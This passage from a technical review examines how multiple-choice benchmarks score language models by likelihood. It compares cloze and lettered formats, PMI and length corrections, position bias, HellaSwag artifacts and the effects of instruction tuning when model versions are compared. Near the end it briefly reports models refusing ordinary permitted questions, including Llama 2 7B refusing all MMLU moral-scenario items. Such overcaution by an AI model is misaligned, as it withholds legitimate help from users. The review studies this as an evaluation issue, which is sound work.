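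The results of Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also suggest caution. One method they tested divides a label's raw probability by its probability after neutral inputs such as "N/A", which is the same arithmetic as PMI. On eight text-classification datasets, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54.2 out of 100 with raw scores and only 15.4 with this correction, measured by macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight. The correction penalised short labels so heavily that the model chose long ones regardless of the input. Dividing by length alone hardly helped, with an average of 54.7. Their own method, which takes the per-token average and then corrects it for the neutral inputs, reached 63.5, but it did worse than raw scores on two datasets with only four or five simple labels.

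These were classification tasks with fixed labels, so the collapse may not carry over to ordinary multiple-choice items, but it does show that the text used in place of the question needs testing. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* also aims to isolate the question's influence, using a score called Normalized Probability Shift by the Question. This score remained stable when the researchers modified the options, while raw and length-normalised scores were affected by superficial features of the options.

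### Whether competition between synonyms explains the errors

Higher accuracy with PMI doesn't prove that synonyms caused the original errors. Holtzman and colleagues tried to test this explanation directly with COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. They reversed each item so that, as in WinoGrande's partial evaluation, the model scored the same text after each option. Synonyms of the options can't take probability from that text, and the raw, per-token and PMI rules all give the same result.

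They conclude that raw scoring improves once the competition is removed, but their figures support this only weakly. With raw scoring, four of the eight model sizes did better on the reversed items than on the original ones, three did worse and one did the same. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while PMI on the original items gave 89.2%. The reversed sentences are also less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

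Wiegreffe and colleagues calculate the maximum probability that synonyms of the options could have. They add up the probabilities of all the options and subtract the sum from 1. If the remainder is smaller than the gap between the two most probable options, synonyms can't have changed which option won. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remainder is 0.10. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45.

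In cloze scoring the remainder is usually much larger. The three options in the bathtub item have a combined probability of about 0.011, which leaves almost 99% for other texts. The sink and the bathtub differ by less than 0.006, so the probability assigned to synonyms could easily have determined which option scored highest, though the calculation can't show whether it did.

Listing the options in the prompt can reduce the probability that falls outside the permitted answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this on six models with MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. When the prompt labelled the options with letters and included one solved example, nearly all the probability fell on the permitted answers. If competition had been the main cause of errors, accuracy should have risen too.

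Accuracy rose with the probability of the options for only some models. FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which had both received further training after pre-training, did well only when the prompt included the options. The base models OPT 30B and curie, a smaller GPT-3, were most accurate when the options had the least probability. On MMLU, the rank correlation between accuracy and the probability of the options was −0.84 for both base models, and 1.00 and 0.98 for the other two. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two always rise together, and −1 means that one always falls as the other rises.

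Another of their tests separates the effect of the question from the effect of the list of options. With no solved examples in the prompt, showing the models the list alone raised the options' combined probability on MMLU from zero to 67% on average, but accuracy stayed near chance. Adding the question raised the combined probability by only 3 percentage points and accuracy by 12. A model can thus put most of its probability on the listed options without favoring the right one.

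This is a strong objection to treating the probability on the options as a measure of ability, but a weaker one to PMI itself. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' experiments, PMI always improved accuracy when the prompt left out the options (the cloze setting), but generally reduced it for the strongest models when the prompt included them. They recommend using a question-only prompt with a correction for base models, and listing the options and applying no correction for instruction-tuned models. They did not test length normalisation.

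### How OLMES chose a rule for each benchmark

Gu and colleagues compared the raw, per-token, per-character and PMI rules in cloze scoring for OLMES. They ran 15 base models on ten benchmarks and counted how often each rule gave the highest accuracy.

| Benchmark | Subject | Rule in OLMES | Models for which it scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, harder part | school science | PMI | 10 of 15 |
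| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | PMI | 8 of 15 |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science | PMI | 15 of 15 |
| ARC-Easy | school science | per character | 13 of 15 |
| HellaSwag | endings to short descriptions | per character | 15 of 15 |
| MMLU | 57 subjects | per character | 7 of 15 |
| PIQA | physical common sense | per character | 7 of 15 |
| Social IQa | social situations | per character | 13 of 15 |
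| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions | raw | 7 of 15 |
| WinoGrande | fill-in-the-blank sentences | raw | all rules equal |

They chose PMI for three benchmarks whose options often contain unexpected words or phrases. On MMLU, PMI was best for the other eight models, but they judged the advantage too small to justify the extra computation. They considered PMI for BoolQ to remove a general preference for "yes" or "no", but decided against it because a model should be able to produce such common words without help, especially after seeing them in the solved examples.

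In OLMES, using one rule per benchmark for all models lowered accuracy only slightly compared with choosing the best rule for each model. The difference was 1.1 percentage points on BoolQ, 0.6 on CommonsenseQA and at most 0.4 on each of the other benchmarks.

Qian and colleagues object that OLMES selects rules by convention and by the accuracy they yield, without explicitly testing how informative the scores are. The criticism is fair, because a higher accuracy can come from a bias that happens to match the answer key, as with the extra letter in "yes". Fixing the rule in advance is still useful for comparing two versions, because changing the rule can reverse the result, and a tester could otherwise choose whichever rule favours the new version.

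Some researchers report accuracy under more than one rule. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026), a paper on a new model design, gives both raw and per-token accuracy for ARC-Easy because the benchmark's answer options differ in length. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) scores every model at every precision with the raw, per-token and PMI rules.

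A tester can apply the length-based rules later to a saved item-level log. PMI also requires each answer's log-likelihood without the question, so the log has to include those values.

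## Scoring the answer's text or its letter

Cloze scoring ranks options by the probability of their text, so it needs corrections for length and common wording. A tester can avoid most of these corrections by listing the options under letters and scoring only the letters, since each letter is a single token. The score then also depends on the model's ability to match letters to options, which a new version can gain or lose while its knowledge of the subject stays the same.

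### One question in three formats

The table shows the question about the Earth's core in each format. All three prompts contain the question and end in "Answer:".

| Format | Options listed in the prompt | Continuations the harness scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | none | " basalt", " iron", " magma", " quartz" |
| Lettered | "A. basalt", "B. iron", "C. magma", "D. quartz" | " A", " B", " C", " D" |
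| Hybrid | "basalt", "iron", "magma", "quartz" | " basalt", " iron", " magma", " quartz" |

Cloze scoring requires the least from a model, which only has to continue a text, as it did in pre-training. But the prompt leaves out the list of options, so the model can't compare them, and an option such as "none of the above" has no meaning on its own. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) measured the effect of leaving out the other options with a related method, in which a model was given one option at a time and rated it from 0 to 100. On 78 MMLU items with an option like "all of the above", GPT-4.1 mini got 53.8% right this way and 75.6% when the prompt included all the options.

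Lettered scoring lets the model compare the listed options. The model has to identify the correct one and then give the highest probability to the letter beside it. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call this last step symbol binding. A model may have learned that Earth's core is mostly iron and still fail to connect iron with the letter B.

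Hybrid scoring lets the model compare the options without using letters. The model can largely copy the chosen text from the prompt, but the score again covers several tokens, so length and wording can affect it. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) uses the same term for a prompt that keeps the letters, so two sets of "hybrid" results may come from different prompts. Hanna and Feng cite an earlier finding that dropping the letters reduced models' bias towards particular options but usually lowered accuracy.

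### Testing whether a model can use the letters

Robinson and colleagues give an example of failed symbol binding. They asked GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and it assigned the highest probability to A. When they put French beans first and pizza last, it still assigned the highest probability to A, so its answer changed from pizza to French beans.

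To measure symbol binding, they present each question with its options in every possible order, or 24 orders for four options. For each question, they find the option text the model picks most often and calculate the share of orders in which the model picks it. They then average this share over all questions. A model that always answers A scores 25%, because each option appears at A in 6 of the 24 orders. A model that picks the same wrong text in every order scores 100%, because the measure doesn't depend on whether the model's answers are correct.

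On 100 questions from OpenBookQA, GPT-2 scored close to 25%. Codex and the largest InstructGPT model scored far higher, at about twice GPT-3's accuracy. Both are fine-tuned from GPT-3, so comparing either with GPT-3 compares a new version with an old one. The table gives their accuracy on OpenBookQA in per cent, with five solved examples.

| Scoring | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
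| Cloze, raw | 35.0 | 41.8 | 43.0 |
| Cloze, per token | 46.8 | 49.6 | 51.4 |
| Cloze, PMI | 57.4 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| Lettered | 41.4 | 77.4 | 83.0 |

From GPT-3 to InstructGPT, accuracy rose by 36 points when scored by the answer's letter, but by only 1 point when scored by its text with PMI. The new version had probably improved mainly at using the list of options, which a tester who looked only at the letter scores might mistake for a large gain in science knowledge.

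### Position preference and how to average it out

A model that is poor at linking letters to their answers may show a position preference, which is a tendency to choose a particular letter or place in the list regardless of the answer there. One sign is that the model picks some letters much more often than they are correct.

Another apparent sign is lower accuracy when the correct option is at a certain letter, but this can mislead if the tester uses only one order of options. In Hanna and Feng's MMLU sample, the correct option was of the "all of the above" kind in 41 items, and it was at D in 37 of them. GPT-4.1 mini rated the options one at a time, without letters, so position couldn't have affected its ratings. It got 77.4% of the items with the correct option at D right, and 82.6% once Hanna and Feng left out those with "all of the above" answers.

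Reordering the options is a better test because it compares each question with itself. The tester can use only the cyclic orders, repeatedly moving the first option to the end until every option has appeared at every letter once. Four options then need four orders instead of all 24.

Averaging over these orders can also remove the preference. Suppose the log-likelihood of a letter is the sum of a part sₖ that depends on the content k beside it and a part bₚ that depends only on the position p. Each content meets every position once, so its average over n cyclic orders is

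sₖ + (b₁ + … + bₙ) ÷ n.

The second term is the same for every option, so it can't affect the ranking. In the invented example below, the model favours whichever option is at A by 0.5. The table leaves out the scores for basalt and quartz because they never score highest.

| Contents of A, B, C, D | Score of iron | Score of magma | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| basalt, iron, magma, quartz | −1.2 | −1.5 | iron |
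| iron, magma, quartz, basalt | −0.7 | −1.5 | iron |
| magma, quartz, basalt, iron | −1.2 | −1.0 | magma |
| quartz, basalt, iron, magma | −1.2 | −1.5 | iron |
| Average | −1.08 | −1.38 | iron |

The averages differ by 0.3, which is exactly how much the two contents would differ without any preference. A real model's preference may vary from question to question, so averaging won't remove it completely. Averaging also takes four passes per item instead of one.

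A check that needs less compute uses only the original order and its reverse. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* does this for every model at every precision, which is useful because quantization may alter a position preference. Comparing the two orders is enough to show that a model is sensitive to order, but averaging over them doesn't fully correct for it. With four options, the first and last appear only at A and D, and the middle two only at B and C, so a preference for the outer or inner positions remains.

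### How often the order changes the answer

Hanna and Feng tested four models on 1,140 MMLU questions and the 1,172 questions in the harder part of ARC, with each question's answer options in every cyclic order. They scored the letter each model wrote rather than comparing the letters' probabilities, so the figures may differ somewhat under likelihood scoring. In the table, "order-sensitive" is the percentage of questions for which reordering the options changed the content the model chose. Hanna and Feng call this the flip rate, which is easy to confuse with the share of items on which two model versions differ. "Spread" is the standard deviation of accuracy across the positions of the correct option, in percentage points.

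| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU order-sensitive | MMLU spread | ARC accuracy | ARC order-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 20.3 | 2.0 | 95.8 | 6.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 22.5 | 0.4 | 94.5 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3 | 31.2 | 2.3 | 89.4 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1 | 54.7 | 5.6 | 77.2 | 30.0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost equally accurate at every position, yet its answer depended on the order of the options for more than a fifth of the MMLU questions. Overall accuracy can hide this because the answers that become correct after reordering can offset those that become wrong. Some of the changes may be noise, since hosted models can answer the same request differently even with random sampling turned off. Hanna and Feng repeated only some of their tests, on 100 questions per benchmark.

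They also tried several ways of making the answers more stable, and a gain in stability often came without a similar gain in accuracy, or the reverse. When GPT-4.1 mini first answered in its own words and then matched that answer to an option, its order-sensitive share on MMLU fell by 7.6 points, with no significant change in accuracy. Asking Llama to reason before answering raised its accuracy by 6.5 points and cut the spread from 5.6 to 0.8, but its answers still depended on the order for 53% of the questions. When a program matched GPT-4.1 mini's own words to the options by text similarity, order had no effect, but accuracy fell to 46.7%.

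A majority vote over the cyclic orders raised accuracy for all four models on both benchmarks, by 0.3 to 3.4 points. Llama, the most order-sensitive model, had the largest gains.

These figures are a strong reason to keep the options in the same order when comparing two versions. If the test software reshuffles them for the second run, a model like Llama could get many items wrong that it got right before, even if the model had not changed.

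### Subtracting the preference from the scores

A tester can also estimate a model's preference for particular labels from scores already in the log. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) averages each label's log-probability over 100 questions in which every label is correct equally often. An unbiased model should give every label about the same average. The method then subtracts these averages from the labels' log-probabilities on the remaining questions, which requires no further passes through the model.

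The study tested 12 open-weight models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families, half of them base models and half instruction-tuned. The questions had yes-or-no answers, three numbered answers or, for MMLU, four lettered answers. Bias was measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between how often the model chooses each label and how often that label is correct. A model that always answers A has a bias of 0.75 on a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often.

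The accuracies of the two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, given in per cent, show how much a label preference can distort a comparison.

| Test | Base | Instruction-tuned | Base, corrected | Instruction-tuned, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (reading, yes or no) | 59.0 | 86.6 | 87.9 | 88.7 |
| ARITH (sums, yes or no) | 74.2 | 78.8 | 86.6 | 84.6 |
| MMLU, humanities | 52.5 | 57.6 | 51.8 | 57.4 |
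| MMLU, STEM | 52.1 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 56.1 |

On bAbI, the instruction-tuned version seems to be 27.6 points better, but only 0.8 points better after correction. On ARITH, the correction turns a 4.6-point gain into a 2.0-point loss. Most of the apparent improvement on these two tests came from a weaker preference for one of the two words.

The correction hardly changed accuracy on MMLU, even where it removed much of the bias. On the STEM questions, the base model's bias fell from 0.146 to 0.038 and its accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. This fits Hanna and Feng's finding that less bias doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. But the same method raised the MMLU accuracy of the older Llama 2 7B by about 12% of its original value, so the small effect isn't a general rule for MMLU.

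The effect of the correction also depends on how the tester estimates the preference. The older method, which estimates it from neutral inputs such as "N/A", lowered the Llama 3.1 base model's accuracy on MMLU by 9.5 to 14 points, depending on the subject area.

Each version needs its own estimate. Bhatt and Ivanova applied corrections from one model to another in the same family. Only 105 of the 1,008 transfers kept at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain.

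### Which format suits which model and task

Gu and colleagues tested their 15 base models in both formats with five solved examples. The table shows the accuracy of five of these models in per cent. Random guessing would score about 25% on both benchmarks.

| Model | ARC-Easy, lettered | ARC-Easy, cloze | HellaSwag, lettered | HellaSwag, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.0 | 63.4 | 23.6 | 48.0 |
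| Falcon-7B | 25.3 | 80.6 | 27.7 | 79.0 |
| Llama2-7B | 70.6 | 84.0 | 41.4 | 78.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 92.4 | 86.6 | 63.8 | 81.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 97.7 | 89.6 | 89.1 | 89.5 |

Falcon-7B does about as well as guessing on school science questions when scored by letter, but gets four out of five right with cloze scoring. Its letter score is therefore useless for detecting regression. For strong models, cloze scoring is the less informative format. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and only 69.0% with cloze scoring. Size isn't the only factor in how well a model answers with letters, since StableLM2-1.6B reached 69.6% on ARC-Easy that way, far above the larger Falcon-7B.

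Which method gives higher accuracy also depends on the task. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families. Without solved examples, lettered scoring gave the higher average on MMLU (63.6% against 40.1%) and ARC-Easy (89.1% against 62.6%), while cloze scoring gave the higher average on HellaSwag (70.8% against 34.4%) and PIQA (78.0% against 60.3%). Lee and colleagues explain that some questions call for comparing the options, while HellaSwag and PIQA ask for a natural continuation of a text, which models learn to produce in pre-training.

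But part of the gap comes from the prompts. The cloze prompts for the question-answering tests contained only the question, without "Answer:" to show that an answer should follow. Adding one solved example raised Qwen3-14B-Base's cloze accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 30.7% to 70.6%. On HellaSwag with letters, one example raised the same model from 36.1% to 89.9%, above its 79.5% in cloze scoring. Gu and colleagues had found that cloze scoring gave better results on HellaSwag for all their models, so that finding doesn't hold for every newer model.

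Lee and colleagues also trained a program to choose a format for each item. On average, it beat the better of the two formats by 5.7 points on HellaSwag and 7.4 on PIQA. But the program's input includes the position of the correct answer, so it could exploit a model's preference for one position. On PIQA, which has two options per item, Llama 3.2 1B scored 76.7% with cloze scoring and 49.1% with letters, about what it would get by always choosing the same letter. If it did always choose the same letter, a program that used letters whenever that letter was correct and cloze scoring otherwise would reach about 88%. The reported figure is 88.4%, so the gain may have little to do with the model's ability.

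There is therefore no single best format. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, compared several scoring methods on items about irony, metaphor and similar uses of language. Scoring the labels worked best for three of their four models, and letting the model write freely worked slightly better for the fourth. They warn that this variation lets researchers pick a favourable method, so it is best to fix the format, as well as the scoring rule, in advance.

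### When a version gains or loses the letter format

Gu and colleagues tracked the MMLU accuracy of OLMo-7B-0424, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, during training. Its accuracy when scored by answer letter stayed at chance for about the first 400 billion tokens, then rose above its cloze accuracy, which levelled off. Two checkpoints on either side of the 400-billion-token mark could therefore differ greatly in letter accuracy but very little in cloze accuracy.

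The same thing happens between finished versions. The OLMo results in the table come from Gu and colleagues' tests with five solved examples, and the others from Lee and colleagues' tests with none.

| Old version → new version | Benchmark | Lettered accuracy | Cloze accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B → OLMo-7B-0424 | CommonsenseQA | 20.8 → 85.8 | 70.8 → 70.4 |
| OLMo-7B → OLMo-7B-0424 | MMLU | 28.3 → 54.4 | 40.5 → 42.4 |
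| Mistral-Small-24B, base → instruction-tuned | HellaSwag | 25.2 → 86.3 | 81.0 → 80.7 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | PIQA | 75.5 → 58.2 | 80.6 → 80.3 |

In the last row, the new version's lettered accuracy on physical common sense is 17 points lower, but its cloze accuracy is almost unchanged. With one solved example, lettered accuracy falls only from 89.6% to 85.3%. Most of the 17-point drop therefore came from how the new version handled the lettered prompt without an example. The remaining 4 points could be a real loss of common sense, and cloze accuracy with one example also fell, by 1.8 points.

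Cloze scores level off even in models that keep improving, so a flat cloze score doesn't prove that a version has learned nothing. But a large gain that appears only when the letter is scored is weak evidence of new knowledge. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) cites a finding that adding multiple-choice questions to the training data can raise MMLU accuracy significantly without improving results on tasks in other formats. Something similar may have happened with OLMo-7B-0424, which scores 85.8% on CommonsenseQA, above Llama3-70B's 83.2%, but is 25 points behind that model on MMLU.

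Testers can detect such cases by scoring both versions in both formats and comparing the versions separately in each format. The OLMES standard instead reports the better of the two scores for each model, which is sensible for ranking models of very different strength but can mislead when comparing versions. For OLMo on CommonsenseQA, it gives a rise from 70.8% to 85.8%, with cloze scoring for the old version and letters for the new one. For the Qwen3 scores in the table, the same rule would give 80.6% and 80.3% and hide the large drop with letters.

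## Whether the highest-scoring option is what the model would say

Cloze and lettered scoring both find the option that a model ranks highest on a fixed list. If that option is correct, testers often conclude that the model knows the answer and would give it to a user. That conclusion assumes that the model would choose from the list at all, and that its choice depends on the question. Comparing two versions also assumes that the score changes only when the model's knowledge does.

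### When the model would write something else

Lettered scoring compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D even if the model would begin its reply with "The" or "Sure". *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often instruction-tuned models would begin with a letter. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the most probable first token was a valid letter on only 9.5% of the questions, and the correct letter on 6.4%. When only the letters were compared with each other, the same model scored 63.1%, far above the 25% expected by chance.

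A reply can start with a valid option letter that isn't the model's answer. For example, it might begin "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article and the model's answer is C.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option letter to which each of six instruction-tuned models gave the highest first-token probability with the option the model chose in its written reply. The models answered MMLU questions under a prompt that asked for a single letter, and a trained classifier identified the option chosen in each reply.

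| Model | Replies that disagree with the top letter | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

These models are old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but two patterns matter for any comparison. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the two methods disagree on one question in ten, yet the accuracies differ by only 0.4 points. A new version may therefore still write the correct answer to a question that it appears to have newly failed under likelihood scoring. The methods can also disagree about the size of an improvement. From Llama 2 13B to 70B, accuracy rises by 13.7 points when scored by first token but by only 8.0 points in the written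 answers, probably because the larger model more often begins with the letter it finally chooses.

Changing the prompt can affect first-token choices more than written answers. Wang and colleagues also used 414 survey questions about public issues, and one of their prompts contained a sample item that ended in "Answer: C". With this prompt, Llama 2 70B's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only asked the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly over the options. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers were more stable than first-token choices when the prompt changed, except for a Mistral model, whose written answers and first-token choices usually matched and were about equally stable.

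A suitable prompt removes much of the disagreement between the highest-scoring letter and the model's written answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU. Four people read a total of 1,000 replies and recorded the option given in each reply. The researchers measured how well the letter ranking agreed with these readings using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and here has a maximum of 100. Kappa was 74.7 when the prompt left the form of the reply open, 90.4 with five solved examples and 94.1 when the prompt required a fixed format. The human readers agreed with each other at 98.5. So for short answers in a fixed format, the highest-scoring letter is usually the one these models would write.

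*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro et al., 2026) compared written answers with likelihood scoring for 51 models of up to 67 billion parameters, with all the options in the prompt. Accuracy rose with model size at a similar rate under both methods, and the difference between the slopes was not significant (p = 0.58). But the correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.54. Likelihood scores follow the broad trend from small models to large ones, but they may not put two similar models in the same order as their written answers do.

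In all these studies, the model could choose its written answer from a list, which users rarely provide. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, therefore gave Qwen2.5-7B the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, without options, and used a program to check its answers. They then measured how well other ways of marking the same problems agreed with the program's results, using Scott's π, another chance-corrected measure, which has a maximum of 1.

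| Method | Agreement with the correctness of free answers (π) |
|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |
| Choosing from listed options | 0.26 |
| A second model compares the free answer with the correct one | 0.97 |

Cloze scoring barely predicted which problems the model could solve. Competition mathematics is an extreme case, because a model normally works through several steps before it answers and cloze scoring allows none. Choosing from a list had a different problem, because recognising a correct answer is often easier than finding one. In 85% of the disagreements between the model's choice and the answer it wrote without seeing the options, the model picked the correct option but could not produce the answer by itself.

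### When the question hardly matters

A model can also rank the correct option highest for reasons unrelated to the question. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, tested this on HellaSwag's 10,042 validation items. They scored each ending by its average log-likelihood per token, first with the preceding description and then without it. In the second run they kept only the first words of the final sentence, where the item had them, so that the endings still made grammatical sense.

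On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. The table gives percentages for five of the ten models. The accuracies are sums of the shares the paper reports for each kind of agreement and disagreement.

| Model | Accuracy with the description | Accuracy without it | Same choice in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 46 | 37 | 71 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62 | 47 | 69 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 70 | 52 | 71 |
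| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84 | 62 | 71 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 87 | 65 | 74 |

Chance is 25%, so the endings alone contain considerable information about which one is correct. In a further run with the eight smaller models, Chizhov and colleagues replaced the description with "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text. Depending on the model, 55% to 71% of the choices stayed the same.

The models' choices can't have stayed the same mainly because the models had memorized the benchmark answers in training, since many of the unchanged choices were wrong. Pythia 1B made the same wrong choice in both runs on 39% of the items and the same correct choice on only 32%.

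A more likely cause is that the correct endings come from existing texts, while an early GPT model wrote the wrong ones. Chizhov and colleagues had a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, review every item. It labelled at least one wrong ending as nonsense in 84.5% of the items, but labelled the correct ending as nonsense in only 1.5%. A model can often reject nonsense without the preceding text. The review also found that 21.1% of the items had another ending as good as the official one, so a model can lose a point for a sensible choice.

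Chizhov and colleagues conclude that HellaSwag doesn't accurately measure common-sense reasoning. That seems right for the overall score, but the description does matter, because including it raises OLMo 2 32B's accuracy by 22 points. A tester can use this difference when comparing versions. Suppose accuracy falls from 84% to 80% with the description in a new version, and from 62% to 58% without it. The description adds 22 points for both versions, so the new one has probably become worse at telling natural sentences from odd ones. If accuracy without the description had stayed at 62%, the new version would more likely have become worse at using the description.

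Removing the faulty items is difficult. Chizhov and colleagues filtered HellaSwag down to 1,525 items, which they call GoldenSwag, and the smaller models then scored below chance when they weren't shown the description. This was partly inevitable, because one filter removed every item that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly without the description. As a stricter check, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from the list of options alone, and tested it on items it had not seen.

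| Benchmark | Accuracy without the question (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 87 | 25 |
| GoldenSwag | 93 | 25 |
| MMLU | 39 | 25 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, up to ten options) | 41 | 10 |

These figures show that the options contain clues to the answer, but not that an ordinary model uses them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. However, fine-tuning a model on similar multiple-choice items could teach it to use such clues, and its score would then rise without any new knowledge of the subject. Testing the model without the questions before and after fine-tuning would help reveal this.

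### What instruction tuning does to the scores

Developers usually compare a base model with its instruction-tuned successor to find out whether the extra training did any harm. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, did this for three pairs of models, taking the option with the highest likelihood as each model's answer. They also measured how evenly the model spread its probability over the options, using normalised entropy. For M options with probabilities p₁ to p_M that add up to 1, this is

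H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_M log p_M) ÷ log M.

H is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if all options have the same amount.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, base → tuned (%) | Entropy, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 71.8 → 71.7 | 0.430 → 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | 85.2 → 82.5 | 0.268 → 0.076 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 59.6 → 59.7 | 0.680 → 0.328 |
| Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | 57.4 → 69.2 | 0.736 → 0.268 |
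| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 0.608 → 0.457 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 70.8 → 75.9 | 0.362 → 0.216 |

Accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same after tuning, but the tuned models always concentrated their probability on fewer options. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, entropy fell by about as much as it would if the top option's probability rose from 70% to 90% and the other three options split the rest equally. Its accuracy barely changed, but the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and how often they were right grew from 1.2 to 22.3 percentage points.

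Qwen's loss of 2.7 points on CommonsenseQA is statistically significant, but the cause is unclear. The model may have lost some everyday knowledge, or the training may have changed how it responds to multiple-choice prompts. Conversational training can move probability from a bare letter to an opening phrase such as "The correct answer is", which makes the probabilities left on the letters a less reliable guide to the answer the model would give.

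Cappelletti and colleagues measured the size of this effect without changing the model's weights. They began the model's reply with the words "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", as if the model had already written them (a technique called prefilling), and then compared the likelihoods of the answer letters. In another run, they instead asked the model in the prompt to answer only with one of the options. The table shows their MMLU accuracy results for two successive generations of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma models.

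| Set-up | Gemma-7B (%) | Gemma-2-9B (%) | Apparent change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 45.9 | 33.9 | −12.0 |
| Request to give only an option | 48.1 | 70.2 | +22.1 |
| Prefilled opening phrase | 52.4 | 72.1 | +19.7 |

With the standard prompt, the newer model seems much worse. Either small addition turns the loss into a gain of about 20 points. The phrase raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 38 points with the same weights, so missing knowledge can't explain the low score.

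Prefilling works less well for some models and tests. It lowered Gemma-7B's accuracy on Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions, from 77.5% to 64.3%. For Phi-4-14B on MMLU, the most probable first token was a valid letter on only 41% of the questions even with prefilling. The researchers also chose their phrase after preliminary trials, so another phrase might give different results. Still, if scores with and without prefilling differ greatly, there is good reason to doubt that a drop in accuracy reflects lost knowledge.

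The prompt format that a tuned model learned in training, called a chat template, has a similar effect. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), adding the template raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's accuracy on English multiple-choice items from 84.5% to 91.0%.

Bondielli and colleagues tried to remove the exam format altogether by having a language model turn each option into a complete statement. For example, "What type of water formation is formed by clouds?" became "The type of water formation formed by clouds is" followed by one of the answers. They then scored each statement without the question or the list of options, and picked the one with the highest average log-likelihood per token. They tested 95 models on 88,910 questions from ten benchmarks.

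Under this method, base and tuned models of the same size did about equally well, and accuracy rose slowly with size. The accuracy of written answers rose steeply with size, and it overtook the accuracy of statement scores at smaller sizes in tuned models than in base models. Bondielli and colleagues infer that instruction tuning mainly improves how a model turns its existing preferences into answers.

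The result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. For most models, the top two statements had almost the same score, so small differences in wording could determine which ranked first. A measure this noisy might stay flat even if the models gained knowledge.

### Abilities that the method can't test

Likelihood scoring measures the probability a model assigns to short texts that someone else has written, without letting the model reason first. Molfese and colleagues found that, in the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU-Redux, eight models averaged 43.1% by letter ranking, compared with 47.2% when they reasoned step by step in writing and a second program extracted the answer. A new version could become worse at such reasoning without its likelihood score changing. A tester could let the model write out its reasoning and then score the letters, but this requires the generated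 text that likelihood scoring is meant to avoid.

Likelihood scoring also misses refusals. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject when Wang and colleagues asked for written answers, because of its safety training. Likelihood scoring still picks a letter for each of these questions and may mark it correct. In the same study, Mistral 7B v0.2 refused survey questions more often than v0.1. If a new version starts refusing ordinary questions, its users will notice a regression that the likelihood score doesn't show. The score can still be useful in that case, because it may show that the model ranks the correct answer highest even for questions it now refuses.

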